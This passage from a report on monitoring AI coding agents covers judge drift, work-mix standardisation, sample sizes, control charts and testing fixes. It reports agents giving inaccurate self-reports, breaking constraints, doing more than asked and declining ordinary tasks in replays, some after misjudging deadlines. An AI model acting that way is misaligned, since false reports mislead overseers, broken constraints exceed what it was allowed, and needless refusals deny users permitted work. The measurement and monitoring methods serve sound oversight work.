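For a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%, a 2-point fall in the flagged share means the true rate fell by about 2.7 points. But a new agent model may write in a way that confuses the judge more often, so people should check a random sample from each month.

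Scoring every old log again may cost too much. Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 judge calls on a varied set of cases. If the new judge gives nearly everything the same score, the operator shouldn't use it. If it ranks the cases differently, the operator has to rescore the old logs or keep the old judge. A simple adjustment is enough only if the new judge is consistently stricter or more lenient. But a small trial can understate how much two judges disagree. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 put a proposal on opposite sides of a cut-off in 12.5% of cases in the trial set and 33% of cases in a larger set.

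A judge behind an online service can also change without notice. To detect this, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, keeps a fixed set of human-labelled cases, called anchors, and has the current judge score some of them at regular intervals. The agent can't affect these old cases, so if their scores shift, the judge must have changed. In one test, Li switched the judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash partway through, and the method attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. The test used rated responses and summaries, which are much shorter than agent logs. The anchors also can't show how a judge handles kinds of error that were unknown when people labelled the cases.

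### Changes in the mix of work

Even with an identical measurement, the overall rate can fall because agents do more of the work in which users report fewer errors. The rates per user turn that Tang and colleagues found were 0.132 breakdowns in editors and 0.051 at the command line. If 20% of turns take place at the command line, the pooled rate is:

0.8 × 0.132 + 0.2 × 0.051 = 0.116

If the command line's share rises to 60%, the pooled rate falls to 0.083. That looks like a 28% improvement, although no agent has improved. The pooled rate can fall even if the agents get worse. In the next table, both rates rise by about 10% while the mix changes.

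| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Editor rate | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| Command-line rate | 0.051 | 0.056 |
| Command-line share of turns | 20% | 60% |
| Pooled rate | 0.116 | 0.092 |
| Standardised rate, with the command line at 20% | 0.116 | 0.127 |

The last row uses standardisation, which applies each period's rates to the same fixed mix of work. It shows the rise that the pooled rate hides. Hospital audits similarly adjust for risk before comparing rates, because some hospitals treat sicker patients.

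Whether the standardised rate rises or falls can depend on which mix the analyst chooses. Suppose the editor rate falls from 0.132 to 0.120 while the command-line rate rises from 0.051 to 0.065. The standardised rate falls from 0.116 to 0.109 if 20% of turns are at the command line, but rises from 0.083 to 0.087 if 60% are. An operator should therefore fix the mix in advance and publish the rate for each group.

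Standardisation corrects only for recorded differences. Besides the type of tool, an operator might group sessions by task, access to live systems and the user's experience. With too many groups, some will contain only a handful of sessions, and one error in such a group can noticeably change the total. A kind of work that is new in the second period has no earlier rate to compare with, so it needs its own line in the results.

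An operator can still use the pooled rate to estimate how many errors to expect from the work its agents now do. The standardised rate is better for judging whether the agents have become more reliable at the same work.

### The trends in programming sessions

Tang and colleagues report that breakdowns per user turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Their straight-line fit has a slope of −0.000264 per day, or a fall of about 0.12 over the whole period. The trend combines editor and command-line sessions, and command-line sessions were concentrated in the later months, so the changing mix must account for some of the fall.

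The shift from editors to the command line probably doesn't explain the whole drop in the pooled rate. If the two groups' rates had stayed at their averages, even a complete switch would have lowered the pooled rate by only 0.081. Something else seems to have changed within at least one group. Better models are an obvious possible cause, but developers may also have chosen different tasks or objected less often as they delegated more.

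Tang and colleagues did check the shares of each type of breakdown separately for editors and the command line.

| Type of breakdown | Share overall | In editors | At the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Rose | Rose, not significantly | Rose, not significantly |
| Faulty code | Fell | Fell | Fell, not significantly |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | Fell | Fell | Fell, not significantly |
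| Doing more than asked | Fell | Fell | Fell, not significantly |
| Misread intent | Fell | Rose, not significantly | Rose, not significantly |

The growth in broken constraints is the best supported of these results, because it is significant in both groups. The evidence that inaccurate self-reporting grew is weaker. False reports make up a larger share of breakdowns at the command line (27%) than in editors (20%), so the shift towards the command line would have raised their overall share anyway. The pooled trend for misread requests is misleading. Their share fell overall but rose slightly in both groups, probably because they make up a smaller share of breakdowns at the command line, where more of the later sessions took place.

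A growing share doesn't mean agents break constraints more often, just as the larger share at the command line didn't mean a higher rate per turn. Tang and colleagues don't report how the rate of each type changed over time, so it isn't clear whether agents broke constraints more or less often per turn.

### How many sessions a comparison needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, an operator needs about this many sessions in each period:

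*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Fall in the share of sessions with an event | Sessions in each period |
|---|---|
| 10% to 5% | 430 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 10,800 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.02% to 0.01% | 235,000 |

To reliably detect that a rare event has become half as common, an operator needs enough sessions to expect about 47 events in the first period and 23 in the second. With 500 sessions in each period, an audit has only about a 25% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%, so a result of "no significant change" would be weak evidence that the rate stayed the same. Reporting the interval for the difference between the two rates shows how uncertain the result is.

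*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, uses a one-sided formula because it tests only for deterioration. It needs about 1,800 runs of each version to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. It reports a deterioration only if the difference is both statistically significant and large enough to matter, so a trivial difference doesn't raise an alarm just because the sample is huge.

Detector errors increase the number of sessions needed. If reviewers find only 70% of events, detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 3,300 sessions in each period instead of 2,300. If the operator counts unchecked flags from a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, detecting the same fall takes about 7,900 sessions in each period. Sessions from the same project resemble each other, which raises all these numbers further.

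When a harm is very rare, comparing random samples from before and after usually won't show whether its rate has changed. The operator can instead compare how often the more common events that lead to it occur.

### Watching the rate continuously

Operators often need to notice a problem before the next audit. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but their first reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback.

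Control charts, which come from manufacturing and are common in hospitals, address this problem. *Sense and sensibility*, a study of rules for reading them, describes the aim as separating natural variation from variation that a change in the process has caused. The simplest version for an error rate is the p-chart, which plots the share of sessions with an error in each week. Its centre line is the average share *p* over a baseline period, and its limits for a week with *n* sessions are:

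*p* ± 3 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the baseline is 10% and reviewers read 400 sessions a week, the limits are 5.5% and 14.5%, so a week at 15% calls for an investigation but a week at 13% does not. A smaller change that lasts can show up as a run of points on one side of the centre line. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a hospital project on intravenous fluids, required eight in a row and a plausible explanation, such as a new intervention. If the rate has not changed, a given set of eight points will all fall on the same side about once in 128 times.

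The limits become too narrow when a detector covers every session. With 100,000 sessions a week, they would be only 0.3 percentage points either side of 10%, and ordinary weekly differences in the work would keep setting off alarms. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* explains a correction that widens the limits according to how much successive points vary. If the points vary four times as much as chance alone would produce, the limits become four times as wide, or about 1.1 points either side. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* describes a comparison of 41 hospitals in which several looked unusual before a related correction, but only one stood out as worse than expected and one as better afterwards.

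A p-chart is also a poor choice for rare events, because most weeks will show zero. A g-chart plots the number of sessions between one event and the next. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures* notes that this count doesn't reset each month, so the chart may reveal a change sooner. A long gap doesn't always mean the rate has fallen, though. If an unsafe state occurs in one session in 1,000, there is a 5% chance of a gap longer than 3,000 sessions.

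Repeating an ordinary significance test after every session is a bad substitute for a control chart, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li tried this with a test at the 5% level on data in which nothing changed, 75% of runs gave a false alarm.

Li's alternative is to keep a running score that starts at 1. After each case, the monitor multiplies the score by a factor that is above 1 if the case is evidence of a change and below 1 if it isn't. The factors are chosen to average no more than 1 if nothing has changed, so the chance that the score ever reaches 20 in that situation is at most 5%, however often anyone checks it.

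Separate charts for different kinds of work can reveal problems that a single chart would hide. When Li simulated a mild decline confined to one topic, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, but one that tracked each topic separately could detect it. Each extra chart adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for each has to be stricter.

*Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) argues that fixed baselines are useless where agents naturally change as they interact, and proposes charts that adapt. But an adaptive baseline can shift as agents slowly get worse and hide the decline, so an operator that uses one should still compare each month with a fixed earlier period.

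### Whether a fix worked

A real change in the rate may have a different cause from the one the operator meant to test. When users complained that Claude had become worse, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes in its agent products and found that the API was unaffected. An operator that introduced a new permission rule in the same weeks could easily have blamed the rule for the decline.

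The rate can also fall after a fix that does nothing, because operators tend to add fixes after an unusually bad month, and the next month will probably be better anyway. The best protection against both problems is to introduce the fix in a randomly chosen half of the projects and compare them with the other half over the same weeks. If that isn't possible, a long baseline at least reduces the effect of any one bad month.

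Few studies track agents' errors after a fix. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, did so for a personal collection of documents and small programs that three agent tools edited daily. Most of the 118 recorded failures come from six weeks in September and October 2026. The same kind of failure recurred after the fix in 39 cases and did not in 8. Whether the other 71 recurred is unknown, mostly because less than a week had passed since the fix.

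Failures recurred after 39 of the 47 fixes with known outcomes (83%), but this doesn't show that 83% of fixes failed. A recurrence could count on the first day, but a failure counted as not having recurred only after at least seven days, so the known cases favour recurrence. Allowing for the unknown cases, the share could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. Of the 118 "fixes", 57 only corrected the affected document and did nothing to prevent another mistake. Recurrence is also a crude measure, because a fix that reduced an error from twenty times a week to once would still count as having failed.

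The count of failures also depended on how hard the author looked. Out-of-date documentation accounted for 48 of the 118 failures, but two full audits on a single day found 35 of those 48. On a control chart, that day would have looked as if the agents had suddenly become worse.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five past failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with each fix and three times without it. The agent declined one of the tasks in every run. In three of the other four, the failure didn't occur even without the fix, so someone comparing results from before and after the fix could have credited it with an improvement that came from a newer model. In the last task, the agent left outdated counts in the documentation in all three runs without an automatic check and in neither of the two completed runs with it.

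These results are only suggestive. Even if a failure occurs in none of three runs, its true rate could be as high as 63%. In two of the three tasks where the failure didn't occur, the replay couldn't show whether the fix was still needed. In one, both versions kept a written rule against the mistake, and in the other, the agent never attempted the dangerous command that the fix would have blocked. The original failures had happened with other models, and the replays weren't perfect copies of the original situation. For example, the agent read the current date from the computer, concluded that old deadlines were close, and declined the task in 7 of the 30 runs.

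The study's author also built the system, wrote most of the fixes, chose the failures to replay and settled disagreements about how to classify them. The data leave out mistakes that the author corrected in conversation without recording them. The study therefore can't show how often fixes work elsewhere, but its method is easy to copy, since the 30 replays took ten minutes and cost about $3.55.

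*DeepEdu-F* (2026) found a similar pattern in a benchmark where an agent received a lesson after each failure. Of 142 failures in 500 tasks, 115 resembled at least one later failure. The study compared error descriptions automatically to identify similar failures. It had no comparable run without the lessons, so the lessons may still have reduced the number of failures.

Anyone testing a fix should also look for new errors that it causes, because an audit that counts only the original error will miss them. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's system, a rule against dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted one. A timer meant to stop agents from editing outdated copies sometimes caused conflicts while the agents were working.
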